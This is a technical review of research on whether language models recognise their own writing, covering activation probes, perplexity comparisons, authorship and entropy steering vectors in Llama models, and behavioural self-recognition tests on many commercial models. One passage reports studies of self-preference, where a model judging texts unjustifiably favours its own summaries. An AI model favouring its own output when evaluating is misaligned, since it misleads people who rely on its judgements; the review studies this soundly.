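An investigator with a copy of the suspected model can examine the text and also use a probe to look for signs of its authorship in the model's activations. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) built probes that distinguished a model's summaries from human ones almost without error. But the probes also classified most summaries by other models as the model's own, so they appear to detect machine writing in general more than the writing of one model.

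### How the probe works

Ardoin and colleagues used 8,192 short BBC news articles, each with a human summary. Four post-trained models summarised the same articles: Mistral's Ministral-3-8B and three Llama models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters. The instructions asked for one neutral sentence, or two at most. Such summaries leave a writer little freedom, so attributing them should be harder than attributing a long answer.

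The researchers built a separate probe for each model, in four steps:

1. The model reads a summary while software records its residual stream at one layer near the middle of the network. This gives one vector per token.
2. The software averages these vectors, so a summary of any length becomes a single vector $r$.
3. A simple classifier called a linear discriminant learns from 80% of the summaries, with labels that show whether the model or a human wrote each one.
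4. The discriminant scores the remaining 20%.

The score of a summary is $w \cdot r$, where the weights are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{own}} - \mu_{\text{human}})$$

The two $\mu$ are the average vectors for the model's own summaries and for the human ones. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in these vectors vary among summaries from the same source. A number gets a large weight if its average differs between the sources but it varies little within each. Suppose one number is 2 higher on average in the model's own summaries, with a standard deviation of 4 within each source, and another is only 0.5 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If they vary independently, their weights are 2/16 and 0.5/0.25, so the number with the smaller difference gets 16 times the weight.

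For the largest Llama model, $r$ has 4,096 entries and $\Sigma$ has more than eight million distinct ones. About 13,000 training summaries are too few to estimate that many values reliably, so the researchers used a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

### Comparison with perplexity

The model read the summaries under two conditions, with the preceding prompt (the article and the instructions) and without it. Ardoin and colleagues also scored each summary by its perplexity, expecting the model's own to score lower. The table shows the AUROC for telling the model's summaries from human ones.

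| Model | Probe, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Probe, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 100% | 99.7% | 99.99% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.99% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.96% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 52.3% |

With the prompt, perplexity is nearly as good as the probe, because the model gives its own summary a high probability, while a human summary contains choices to which it gives a lower one. Without the prompt, perplexity is useless for the Llama models, probably because names, places and events are hard to predict without the article, whoever wrote the summary, and this outweighs the difference between authors.

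Ministral's score was 32.3% because the human summaries usually had lower perplexity than its own. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that Ministral's training data may have overlapped with the BBC material. Attributing the higher-perplexity summaries to Ministral instead would have scored 67.7%, but knowing to reverse the rule would have required labelled examples.

The probe has such examples, and it also gets more information about each text than perplexity provides. Perplexity reduces a text to one number, so a summary with an unusual name and a summary with unusual phrasing can get the same score. The model's activations can still differ between the two. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites earlier research that found information in the residual stream that is missing from the model's next-token predictions.

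The comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled summaries by the same authors it was later tested on, while perplexity had no training and a direction fixed in advance. The results show that a trained probe works where untrained perplexity fails, but showing that activations hold more evidence than the words themselves would require a comparison with a text classifier trained on the same labels.

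### Activations compared with words

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, made that comparison for a related task, distinguishing human-written from AI-written German texts. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. The probes used the activations of six open base models and their post-trained versions, none of which had written the texts. After conversion to AUROC, the median probe's scores were about 83% on the chats, 97% on the newspaper segments and more than 99% on the textbook summaries.

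A classifier that only counted words and word pairs scored 89% on the chats and at least 99% on the other two collections. Even a probe on the average input embedding, which represents the tokens before the first layer processes them, scored about 85% on the chats. In these tests, the models' processing added little to what a word count provides.

Ardoin and colleagues' comparison of layers fits this result. Their probes worked about equally well at every layer after the first, with AUROC varying by at most 1.2 percentage points within a model. For Llama-3.1-8B without the prompt, even the first layer reached about 97%, only 1.8 points below the best layer. They conclude that the signal is distributed throughout the network. Much of it could be word choice, which is available from the start and which later layers preserve.

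The researchers also ruled out some simpler cues. Human summaries averaged about 26 tokens, the Llama models' 27 to 31 and Ministral's 44, so length could have revealed who wrote a summary. They converted all the summaries to lower case, removed the punctuation and kept only the 10% of pairs closest in length. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

Subject matter made little difference either. When a probe for Llama-3.1-8B was trained on one section of the news and tested on another, the lowest AUROC was 99.5%, for training on technology and testing on entertainment. But every human summary came from the BBC, so with only two sources to separate, a probe could succeed by learning the BBC's style and attributing everything else to the model.

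A larger change in the kind of text can reverse a probe's predictions. Laubrock tested probes trained on newspaper segments on the chat messages. In two Gemma models the AUROC was about 37%, so the probes tended to rate human messages as more machine-like than AI ones. The models that wrote the AI messages were told to sound like people in a group chat, and many of the messages also imitated a particular student's style. In a collection like this, human messages may have more of the features that mark machine writing in newspapers.

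### Own text or machine text

A probe that separates a model's summaries from human ones may be detecting that model's writing or machine writing in general. To find out which, Ardoin and colleagues tested each probe on summaries by the other three models. In the table, each row shows the model whose activations and summaries the probe was trained on, and each column shows the model that wrote the test summaries.

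| Probe's model | Text by Ministral | Text by Llama 8B | Text by Llama 3B | Text by Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 99.9% | 80.9% | 80.7% | 77.1% |
| Llama 8B | 98.7% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3B | 98.6% | 96.5% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Llama 1B | 98.1% | 94.9% | 95.1% | 97.7% |

High accuracy outside the diagonal is evidence against self-recognition, because the test counts a probe as correct when it puts another model's summary in the same class as summaries by the probe's own model. All three Llama probes were slightly more accurate on Ministral's summaries than on those by their own model. A probe that detected Llama's writing in particular should have put Ministral's summaries in the other class.

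Some results suggest that the probes pick up model-specific evidence. Each Llama probe was 1.5 to 4.5 points more accurate on its own model's summaries than on those by the other Llama models. The Ministral probe was about 20 points less accurate on the Llama summaries than on its own model's, and Ardoin and colleagues conclude that the activations contain model-specific traces that other models only partly share. But that probe also accepted many summaries by other models. It accepted about 62% of Llama-3.1-8B's, assuming that half the test summaries were human and that it classified nearly all of those correctly. Length may also explain some of the drop, since the Llama summaries were much closer in length to the human ones than Ministral's were.

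A model's activations can also provide good evidence about text the model didn't write. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3-8B as it read human and machine texts. When the machine texts came from GPT-4, the AUROC was 99.3%. Probes trained on text from one of the other generators (a Cohere, Llama or Mistral model) still had an average AUROC of 98.1% on GPT-4's text. The probes came close to their best performance with between 10 and 100 labelled examples.

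This transfer probably occurs because machine texts differ from human ones in a similar direction of activation space. Quaremba and colleagues found that probe directions were closely aligned within each collection of texts and moderately aligned between collections. They also found that activations vary along fewer dimensions for machine text than for human text. They caution that their results don't establish a universal direction, and the reversal between newspapers and chats supports that caution. Still, a shared direction could explain most of the Llama probes' success without any self-recognition.

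### Separating a model's text from other models' text

A more direct test compares a model's writing with other models' writing instead of human text. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cognitive Surgery*, using answers to the same questions on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. They gave a model one answer at a time, asked whether the answer was its own, and recorded the final-layer activations at the last token.

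From 400 answers per source, they found the 64 directions that best captured each source's activations. They then assigned a new answer to the source whose directions captured more of its activation vector. If the columns of $V_s$ are the 64 directions for the model's own text and those of $V_o$ are the directions for the other source, an answer with activation $h$ counts as the model's own when

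$$\lVert V_s^{\top}h \rVert > \lVert V_o^{\top}h \rVert$$

The table shows how often the method was right when one source was the model itself and the other was the source named in the column. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model reading the text | Human | ChatGPT | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% | 94.3% | – | 65.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 76.1% | 63.5% | – | 60.0% |
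| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 98.3% | 95.0% | 86.3% | 72.5% | – |

The probes separated Qwen's and DeepSeek's text from human text almost perfectly, but were much worse at separating it from Llama's. A high score against human writing is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe can identify one model among several. Every result is above 50%, so the activations do contain some evidence about which model wrote a text.

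The method limits some of these scores. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 67.3% against human text here, while the linear discriminant got an AUROC above 99% from the same model on news summaries. The tasks and measures differ, but the gap illustrates why a low probe score doesn't prove that the information is missing from the activations.

Even a good score in this table wouldn't show that a model has special access to its own authorship. To test for that, researchers would also need to pass the same Qwen and Llama answers through a third model. If the third model's activations separated them equally well, Qwen would have no advantage in reading its own text. Zhou and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they do report that asking the authorship question made Qwen's own answers stand out more from the rest and blurred the boundary between human and ChatGPT answers. This may mean that the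 model treats its own text differently, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two-dimensional maps.

Ardoin and colleagues also added a random vector to a model's activations as it wrote, creating a signature that a classifier could later use to tell apart copies of the same model.

### Readable information and used information

A working probe shows that authorship information can be read from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. Whether the model uses it also depends on the task. For example, the model might use a text's style to predict the next word but not to answer a question about who wrote it.

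Zhou and colleagues describe their method as awakening a model's awareness of its own text. Before the intervention, the models' answers about authorship averaged between 39% and 49% correct. The software then used the researchers' rule to classify who had written the text, and pushed the final activations towards the matching answer. This improved the answers, but the rule determined them, and the models hadn't begun to use the information themselves.

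Laubrock found an even larger gap between the information probes could read from a model's activations and the model's answers. Probes on the newspaper segments scored at least 88% in every model. But when post-trained Qwen3-8B was prompted to classify each segment as human-written or AI-written, its answer probabilities had an AUROC of only 24%, because it tended to give human segments a higher probability of being AI-written than it gave AI segments.

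A correlation between activations and answers also doesn't by itself show that the model uses those activations to answer. G. measured the distance between Llama's average activations under each of 22 personas and its average activations as the default assistant. The greater the distance, the less often the assistant claimed to have written that persona's text, with a correlation of −0.88. But how unusual the persona's writing is could explain both the distance and the answers, and G. doesn't claim to have identified the mechanism that produces the answers.

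Testing whether a model uses the authorship information in its activations requires changing them. One method is activation patching, which *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes as overwriting some of a model's activations with values from another input and checking whether its predictions change. Laubrock instead took the replacement values from another version of the same model. When judging whether textbook summaries were AI-written, the base version of Apertus, an open model, had an AUROC of 62%, and the fine-tuned version had 49%.

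Laubrock replaced the fine-tuned model's activations for the summary with those of the base model halfway through the network, and the AUROC stayed near chance, at 47%. Replacing the activations for the question after the summary raised it to 61%. At that depth, the difference between the two versions' answers therefore came from how they processed the question. The summary's activations could still matter, because the later tokens had already drawn on them in earlier layers. When Laubrock made the same replacement in those layers, the summary's activations accounted for part of the difference.

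## Changing a model's authorship claims by steering its activations

Two studies changed a Llama model's answers about authorship by adding a single vector to its activations. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, made an 8-billion-parameter model claim or deny writing almost any text. G. later shifted a 70-billion-parameter model's claims across nearly the same range, using a vector derived from entropy instead of authorship. One vector can evidently control the answer, but these results are much weaker evidence about how the models normally reach it.

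### Building the authorship vector

Ackerman and Panickssery used texts written by Llama3-8b-Instruct and by people. Three of their collections contained short texts such as summaries, and a fourth contained continuations of a given opening. They showed the model one text at a time and kept 734 pairs of one model-written and one human-written text on which it had answered confidently and correctly.

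They then asked about these texts again, offering two answers labelled A and B. They varied the wording (for example, "Me" and "Someone else") and made each letter stand for the model's own authorship equally often. The model was right about 68% of the time. The researchers kept the 290 pairs where it was right about both texts, recorded the model's activations over the last ten tokens, and subtracted the average for human texts from the average for its own. The most useful of the resulting vectors came from just before the answer.

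Because the model was right about every selected text, it was always about to claim the texts it had written and deny the others. The vector therefore mixes who wrote the text with the answer the model was about to give. Comparing human texts that the model wrongly claimed with human texts that it correctly denied would have helped to separate the two.

The vector could also have picked up a preference for particular words or letters. To reduce this, the researchers used simple prompts that told the model to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or words like "I" or "He". The activation differences between these prompts gave a second vector, $n$, and they removed the part of the authorship vector $v$ that pointed along it:

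$$v' = v - \frac{v\cdot n}{n\cdot n}\,n$$

To check what remained, they translated the vector into the tokens it would favour. One direction favoured words such as "my" and "I", and the opposite direction favoured "their" and "other".

The direction depends partly on the task. Vectors from the three collections of short texts had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.90 with each other, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to the vector from the continuations was only about 0.5, though that is still far higher than expected for random vectors with thousands of dimensions.

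### Adding the vector

The researchers steered the model by adding $\alpha v$ to its residual stream, where $v$ is a vector of length 1 and $\alpha$ is a multiplier. Steering worked best with multipliers of 3 to 6 at layers 14 to 16 of the model's 32. In the first test set, adding the vector made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any, whoever the real author was.

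Larger multipliers were less reliable. At layer 16, a multiplier of 10 made the model claim authorship of about 80% of the texts it hadn't written, compared with about 35% without steering. Strong steering in early layers often produced nonsense. The best layers were similar for texts that hadn't been used to build the vector, including answers from Quora.

Steering also worked when the model could answer freely. When asked who wrote a news report about election lawsuits, the model suggested a journalist, but with the vector added it replied, "I think that I wrote this!" Subtracting the vector made the model deny writing a typical assistant reply, which it had said it would probably write when it wasn't steered. It justified the denial by saying the reply was more formal than its usual tone. A model can therefore give a reasonable-sounding explanation for its answer about authorship even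 when something else determined that answer.

### Changing only the text being read

In another experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector to every token of the text being judged, at every layer, but not at the answer position. This also made the model claim or deny writing the text. When they showed it two texts and asked which one it had written, the same method could switch its choice. The possible answers were "1" and "2", so a general tendency to say "yes" can't explain the switch. The vector apparently made the model treat one text as its own.

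The researchers describe this as changing the model's perception of the text. But later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones, so a simpler possibility is that the added vector carries over from the text to the answer without making the writing style seem any different to the model.

Removing the vector from the text had little effect. If it had none, the probability of the correct answer would have fallen in about half the trials. It fell in 55.6% and 58.1% of trials with single texts from two collections, and in 52.9% (compatible with chance) and 55.9% of trials with pairs. Most of the model's evidence about a text must therefore lie outside this vector, as Ackerman and Panickssery expected of a vector built from a few hundred short texts.

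### Removing the vector before the answer

The researchers also removed the vector at the position where the model answers by replacing $r$ with $r - (v\cdot r)\,v$. At layer 16, this reduced authorship claims from about 50% to under 30% in three collections of texts. It had no effect on unrelated tasks or on the base model. Removing the vector gives better evidence than adding it that the model uses something along this direction, because removal doesn't introduce a large outside signal.

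However, this result concerns how often the model claims texts in general, which can fall without the model losing any ability to recognise its own work. Suppose the model claims 60% of its own texts and 40% of other people's, and removing the vector lowers these rates to 38% and 18%. The overall claim rate falls from 50% to 28%, but balanced accuracy remains 60%. The two rates would have to move closer together to show that the vector supports recognition.

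Setting the vector's contribution to zero may also push the model towards an answer. If the contribution is usually positive when the model answers such questions, zero is an unusually low value. A fairer test would replace the contribution with its average over the model's own texts and human texts.

### Authorship, self or agreement

A vector that made the model say "yes" to everything would also make it claim every text. To check whether their vector did this, Ackerman and Panickssery steered the model on an unrelated yes-or-no task about people's names. At layer 16, adding the vector had no effect, but subtracting it had a modest effect when the multiplier was high enough. Another unrelated task gave similar results. They suggest that the direction runs from "self" to "not self", and that the "not self" end overlaps with negation in general.

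The vector still carries a preference between the answer letters A and B, despite the attempt to remove it. When the researchers asked for the Roman numeral for one, the model answered A when they added the vector and B when they subtracted it. This happened in all three arrangements they tried, including one in which A was the wrong numeral.

This preference for answer A weakens some of their more striking examples. With the vector added, the model said it was Optimus Prime, which the question described as Tesla's humanoid robot, but "I am" was answer A. In another test, the researchers told the model that someone else had written a text and asked whether it agreed. Adding the vector changed its answer to "No" when "No" was A, but didn't change it when "Yes" was A. A preference for A would explain both results.

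But the vector also made the model choose "The author is myself" when that was answer B, and "Mine" over "Someone else's" when the answers had no letters. Together with the free-form answer about the news report, these examples suggest that the vector does affect claims of authorship.

A few examples suggest that the vector represents something broader than authorship. Asked for an example of an AI assistant, the steered model described one called Samantha that helps "me (a human)". The model used the first person more, but showed little sign of a stronger sense of being an AI. Subtracting the vector made it abbreviate Maine as "Mn" instead of "Me". These are single replies, so they only illustrate the possibility of a broader effect.

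Another interpretation is that the vector represents typical assistant writing. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and supportive, while those at the other end included hostile forum comments and technical prose. Ackerman and Panickssery note that the two groups resemble what post-training encourages and discourages, respectively. They built the vector only from the model's own texts and human ones, so it could separate those without distinguishing Llama's writing from another assistant's. The probes in the previous section had the same weakness and classified many summaries by other models as the model's own.

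### Why control doesn't prove detection

Adding a large vector to a model's activations can change its answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, show this with a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B that responds to unfamiliar films, cities and other subjects. Strong steering with this feature made the model decline to answer questions. But when they took a matched question about a familiar subject and set the feature to a value it naturally takes for an unfamiliar one, the model's behaviour changed very little.

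The same test could apply to authorship. A researcher would measure how active the vector is when the model reads its own text, copy that value into the model as it reads a human text, and calculate

$$\rho = \frac{C_{\text{copied}} - C_{\text{human}}}{C_{\text{own}} - C_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{own}}$ and $C_{\text{human}}$ are the normal claim rates for the two kinds of text, and $C_{\text{copied}}$ is the rate for human texts after copying. If a model claims 85% of its own texts and 16% of human ones, and copying raises the second figure to 30%, then $\rho$ is 14/69, so the vector's natural value would account for about a fifth of the difference. Neither Llama study reports this test.

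Ackerman and Panickssery measured the vector's activity without steering. On average, it was slightly higher on the model's own texts than on human ones, but this was also true in the base model. The activity correlated with the probability of claiming a text only in the chat model. Those correlations were between 0.11 and 0.14 in magnitude, which accounts for 1% to 2% of the variation in the model's answers. The correlation was much higher at the answer position, but any direction that carries the upcoming answer would correlate with that answer there.

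Steering with other vectors of the same length is another useful control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) did this for vectors that represent tasks. In a Llama model, only the intended vector had a large effect, 0.82 on a normalised scale. In a Qwen model, three comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67, higher than the intended one at 0.54. Ackerman and Panickssery tried their vector on other tasks, but report no test of other vectors on the authorship task.

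How well a vector steers is also weak evidence of how well it detects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features that closely match the input steer relatively poorly, while features with a strong effect on the output steer well. On a different task, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found no relationship between how well a probe detected a property and how well steering changed it.

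Work on self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text too highly, raises a similar problem. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it compared its own summaries with GPT-3.5's. The study classed a preference for Llama's own summary as unjustified if at least two of three other models preferred GPT-3.5's. Steering vectors built from average activation differences reversed 97% of the unjustified preferences, but also 87% to 93% of the justified ones. They reversed only 20% to 23% of the choices where Llama and the other models all preferred GPT-3.5's summary. Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that self-preference may involve several directions or a nonlinear pattern. But a single vector that favoured GPT-3.5's summary regardless of quality would produce similar figures.

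### Steering an entropy direction

G. asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct who had written each of 40 summaries, 20 of them its own and 20 by people. Without steering, the average probability of the answer "Me" was 85% for its own summaries and 16% for the human ones.

To build the vector, G. grouped activations by how uncertain the model would be one token later (its entropy) and found the main direction in which they changed as entropy changed. G. then added this vector to the first 29 of the model's 80 layers to push the model towards low or high entropy. The table gives the average probability of "Me" under the strongest steering.

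| Tokens steered | Push | Own summaries | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 85% | 16% |
| All | Low entropy | 99% | 99% |
| All | High entropy | 5% | 5% |
| Before the summary | Low entropy | Little change | 71% |
| The summary only | Either | 6% | Stays low |

When G. steered every token, the model claimed to have written almost everything or almost nothing, much as Llama3-8b did with the authorship vector. Steering only the tokens before the summary was enough to make it claim most human-written summaries. These tokens contain the instructions but none of the text the model has to judge.

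This matters because Llama reads from left to right, so its activations on the tokens before the summary can't depend on the summary. If the instructions are the same, these activations are identical whether Llama or a person wrote the summary. Steering them could make the model more likely to claim any text as its own, or change how it processes the summary that follows.

G. found that about 90% of the vector's effect came from the part that tracks a running average of entropy over earlier tokens. G. interprets this to mean that the model accumulates this quantity as it reads and uses it when it answers. That could explain how the model gathers evidence from the summary itself, but it cannot explain how the model gets evidence about the author from the tokens before the summary.

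After a strong push of the summary tokens towards either low or high entropy, the model denied writing its own summaries, and it never claimed the human ones. This also counts against a simple rule that low entropy means "mine", because under that rule the push towards low entropy should have increased claims. The steering may have distorted the activations so much that the summary no longer resembled anything the model would write. In the smaller Llama, by contrast, adding the authorship vector to the text increased claims and subtracting it reduced them.

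It is also unclear whether the vector works by changing the model's uncertainty. In the experiments by Asvin G. and Lindsey described earlier, steering along a related entropy direction barely changed the same model's output entropy. G. reports no control task in which "Me" and "Someone else" are the possible answers to a question unrelated to authorship, so the vector might make the model more likely to answer "Me" in general.

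Without steering, no single direction predicted the answers well. Across 100 summaries, some by Llama and some by people, the best predictor was the direction for a running average of surprise, read from the summary tokens. Its correlation with the probability of "Me" was about 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Even that may overstate this direction's role, because in a mixed set of texts any property that differs between Llama's writing and people's will correlate with the answers to some extent.

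G. concludes that the model relies on several partly overlapping signals, so no single signal closely predicts its answers. Strong steering along a direction that the model uses little in ordinary reading would also produce this pattern.

### One self direction or several

If a model used a single direction in its activations to recognize its own text, steering along that direction should change its answers about authorship, and the direction's activity without steering should predict them. Both studies found that steering changed the answers. Without steering, the direction's activity predicted the answers weakly in Llama3-8b and at best moderately in the 70-billion-parameter model.

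Two quite different procedures also produced vectors that control the answer. They could have found parts of the same mechanism, but the studies can't show this because each used a different model. Researchers could test this by building both vectors in one model, measuring the angle between them, and checking whether entropy steering still works after removing the authorship vector.

The layers where steering worked are compatible with a process in stages. In Llama3-8b, the model's own text activated the authorship vector most clearly in layers 4 to 6, even without a question about authorship. The answer formed around layer 16, and removing the vector after that had no effect. G. found that the first 20 to 30 layers of the larger model mattered most. A model could detect several cues in early layers and combine them into a single decision later. If so, a vector that controls the decision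 would reveal little about the cues.

Findings on the role of entropy are also in some tension. Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity hardly predicted Llama3-8b's answers, with correlations of at most 0.16. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest this is because a model's stated judgements use a different mechanism from the one that lowers its entropy on its own text. But steering with G.'s entropy vector changed stated judgements almost completely. Either the two mechanisms converge before the model answers, or strong steering connects them artificially.

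All this evidence comes from two post-trained Llama models that Meta released in 2024, and G.'s steering test used only 40 summaries. Ackerman and Panickssery expect their findings to extend to larger models and other families, partly because Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised its own text better than Llama3-8b did, but that result doesn't show that Claude has a similar vector.

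## What models answer when asked whether they wrote a text

Since 2023, researchers have asked dozens of models whether they wrote a text, with results ranging from accuracy above 80% to no recognition. Most of the high scores come from tests in which a model compares two texts and can succeed by picking the longer or better one. When models judge a single text, their accuracy is usually close to chance.

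### The early disagreement

*AI Content Self-Detection for Transformer-based Large Language Models* (2023), one of the first tests of whether models recognize their own writing, found that ChatGPT and Google's Bard could distinguish their own text from human text with high accuracy, but Claude couldn't. When the models paraphrased existing texts, Claude seemed able to detect its own paraphrases, while ChatGPT no longer could.

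*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) added other models' text to the test. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles that also had human summaries. The researchers showed each model two summaries of an article, one of them its own, and asked which it had written. They swapped the order, asked again and averaged the two results. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those by humans and the other two models, where guessing would give 50%.

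Averaging hides how often the answer depended on the order of the summaries. When the order changed, GPT-4 switched to the other summary 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%, so a single answer from Llama 2 mostly reflected the order. These rates also include questions about which summary was better.

Accuracy also depended on who wrote the other summary. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 couldn't distinguish its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 had trouble distinguishing its own from GPT-4's. When the models were shown a single summary and asked whether they had written it, only GPT-4 did meaningfully better than chance, and it rarely answered yes, even for its own summaries.

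After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% accuracy at recognising their own summaries. The summaries therefore contained enough cues to identify which model wrote them, and the models could learn to use those cues. But training on the right answers turns a model into a classifier like those described earlier, so this result doesn't show that either model recognised its own writing before fine-tuning.

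Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested whether ten models could recognize their own answers and found no consistent ability to do so. They adapted the security questions that banks use to verify customers. Each model wrote questions whose answers should help it identify itself, such as a request to invent an entity with three unusual powers. All ten models answered a sample of these questions without being told their purpose, and the researchers removed answers that named a model or company. Each model then had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five answers.

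When asked which answer it had written, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time. GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The models largely agreed on whose answers to pick, and the resulting order resembled public rankings of ability, except for GPT-4. When Davidson and colleagues instead asked which answer a model preferred, the pattern barely changed. They conclude that the models were choosing the answer they considered best.

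A few questions did work, with accuracy above 90% for some models. The answers to these questions often had a characteristic opening, refusal or layout. Models did no better on questions they had written themselves than on other models' questions.

A preference for better answers would also explain much of what Panickssery and colleagues found, since GPT-4 was their strongest model and the weaker models failed to recognize their own summaries alongside a stronger model's. It wouldn't explain why GPT-4 was no better at telling its own summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, although Llama 2 was the weaker model. A third early study, by Laine and colleagues, also found some models clearly above chance, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

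### Controls for length, training and perplexity

Before building the authorship vector described in the previous section, Ackerman and Panickssery tested simpler explanations for Llama3-8b-Instruct's success at recognizing its own text. Shown pairs of texts, the model distinguished its own from human text in all four collections, and from other models' text in three. However, its own texts were usually longer, and it used length to choose between the two texts in a pair.

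The researchers therefore cut all the texts to the same number of characters. The model then lost most or all of its ability to tell its own text from other models' text, except for text by the Llama base model, which was sometimes garbled. It could still tell its own text from human text, though usually less well. In one collection, its accuracy against human text rose because the human texts had been longer and their length had misled it.

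Length can be a fair cue, since a model could have learned that it tends to write long answers. The base model also used length to tell the authors apart in two of the collections, but it identified the shorter texts as its own, although its texts were longer. The chat model correctly chose the longer texts, perhaps because post-training had taught it what its answers look like. It may instead have learned that longer answers are better, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

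When the researchers showed one text at a time, the chat model scored between 57.2% and 65.8% at distinguishing its own text from human text in three collections. In the fourth it scored 52.3%, which is compatible with chance, and the base model was at chance in all four. This measure is more lenient than balanced accuracy because it counts how often the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human one. The model could therefore score well while answering "No" to both.

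Perplexity would have been a better guide than the model's answers in most of the paired comparisons. The model's texts had much lower perplexity than human ones in all four collections, yet its choices hardly followed perplexity. The model computes the token probabilities behind perplexity whenever it reads a text, so it apparently had useful evidence that its answers didn't reflect.

### Claims about single texts by ten models

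Bai and colleagues asked newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, about one text at a time. Ten models responded to 20 prompts for creative writing, technical explanations and opinion essays, producing 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words. Every model then judged every text.

When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right 82.1% of the time on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. No model's F1 score reached 30%. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never answered "yes", while GLM did so for nearly half of the texts.

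The drop in accuracy on longer texts may only reflect that models more often claimed to have written them, which lowers accuracy when most texts are by other models. It does not necessarily mean that length makes recognition harder. One model's accuracy on the long texts was 11.4%, close to the 10% it would get by claiming to have written every text.

In another task, each model chose the author from a list of all ten. Between 10% and 11% of the answers were right, compared with 10% for guessing. (The paper's introduction gives 10.3% for the short texts and 10.9% for the long ones, while its results section gives the reverse.) Telling the models beforehand that one of the ten had written the text made little difference.

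GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses for the short texts and 97.7% for the long ones. Even with this bias, the guessing models could have scored about 42% on the long texts if they had recognised every text by a GPT or Claude model. They scored far lower, so they must also have been poor at identifying those models' texts. GPT-4.1 named itself as the author every time, so it was right only for the tenth of the texts that it had written.

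### Recognising code

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked GPT-5 and four small, fast or open models whether they had written pieces of Python code. The models first solved three sets of programming problems. They then judged solutions one at a time, a third of which were their own.

The models differed widely in how often they claimed to have written the code. GPT-5 never answered "yes" for any of 1,668 solutions and declined to answer about 5% to 10% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed at most 6% of the solutions in any set, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed 58% to 97%. Balanced accuracy was nevertheless between 49.4% and 58.2% for every model on every set. Grok had the highest score, claiming 89% of its own solutions and 72% of other models'.

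GPT-5 might still have given "yes" a slightly higher probability for its own solutions, but the study recorded only the final answers.

The models were often far from chance when they had to choose between two solutions to the same problem, as the table shows.

| Model asked | Other author | Pairs where its own code was longer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% |
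| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 53% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6% | 30.5% |

Claude Haiku seemed good at recognising its own code when the alternative was DeepSeek's, and very bad at it when the alternative was GPT-5's. Across all 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was longer. A program that always chose the longer solution would have been right on 97.5% of GPT-5's pairs with Grok, well above GPT-5's own score.

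To test whether such surface features explained the results, the researchers removed comments, type annotations and docstrings (notes that document a function). They also renamed local variables. The cleaned programs still passed the same tests. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 81.9% to 45.2%, but a trained classifier still picked the right author for 93.9% of those pairs. GPT-5 had apparently relied on the documentation and couldn't use the cues that remained.

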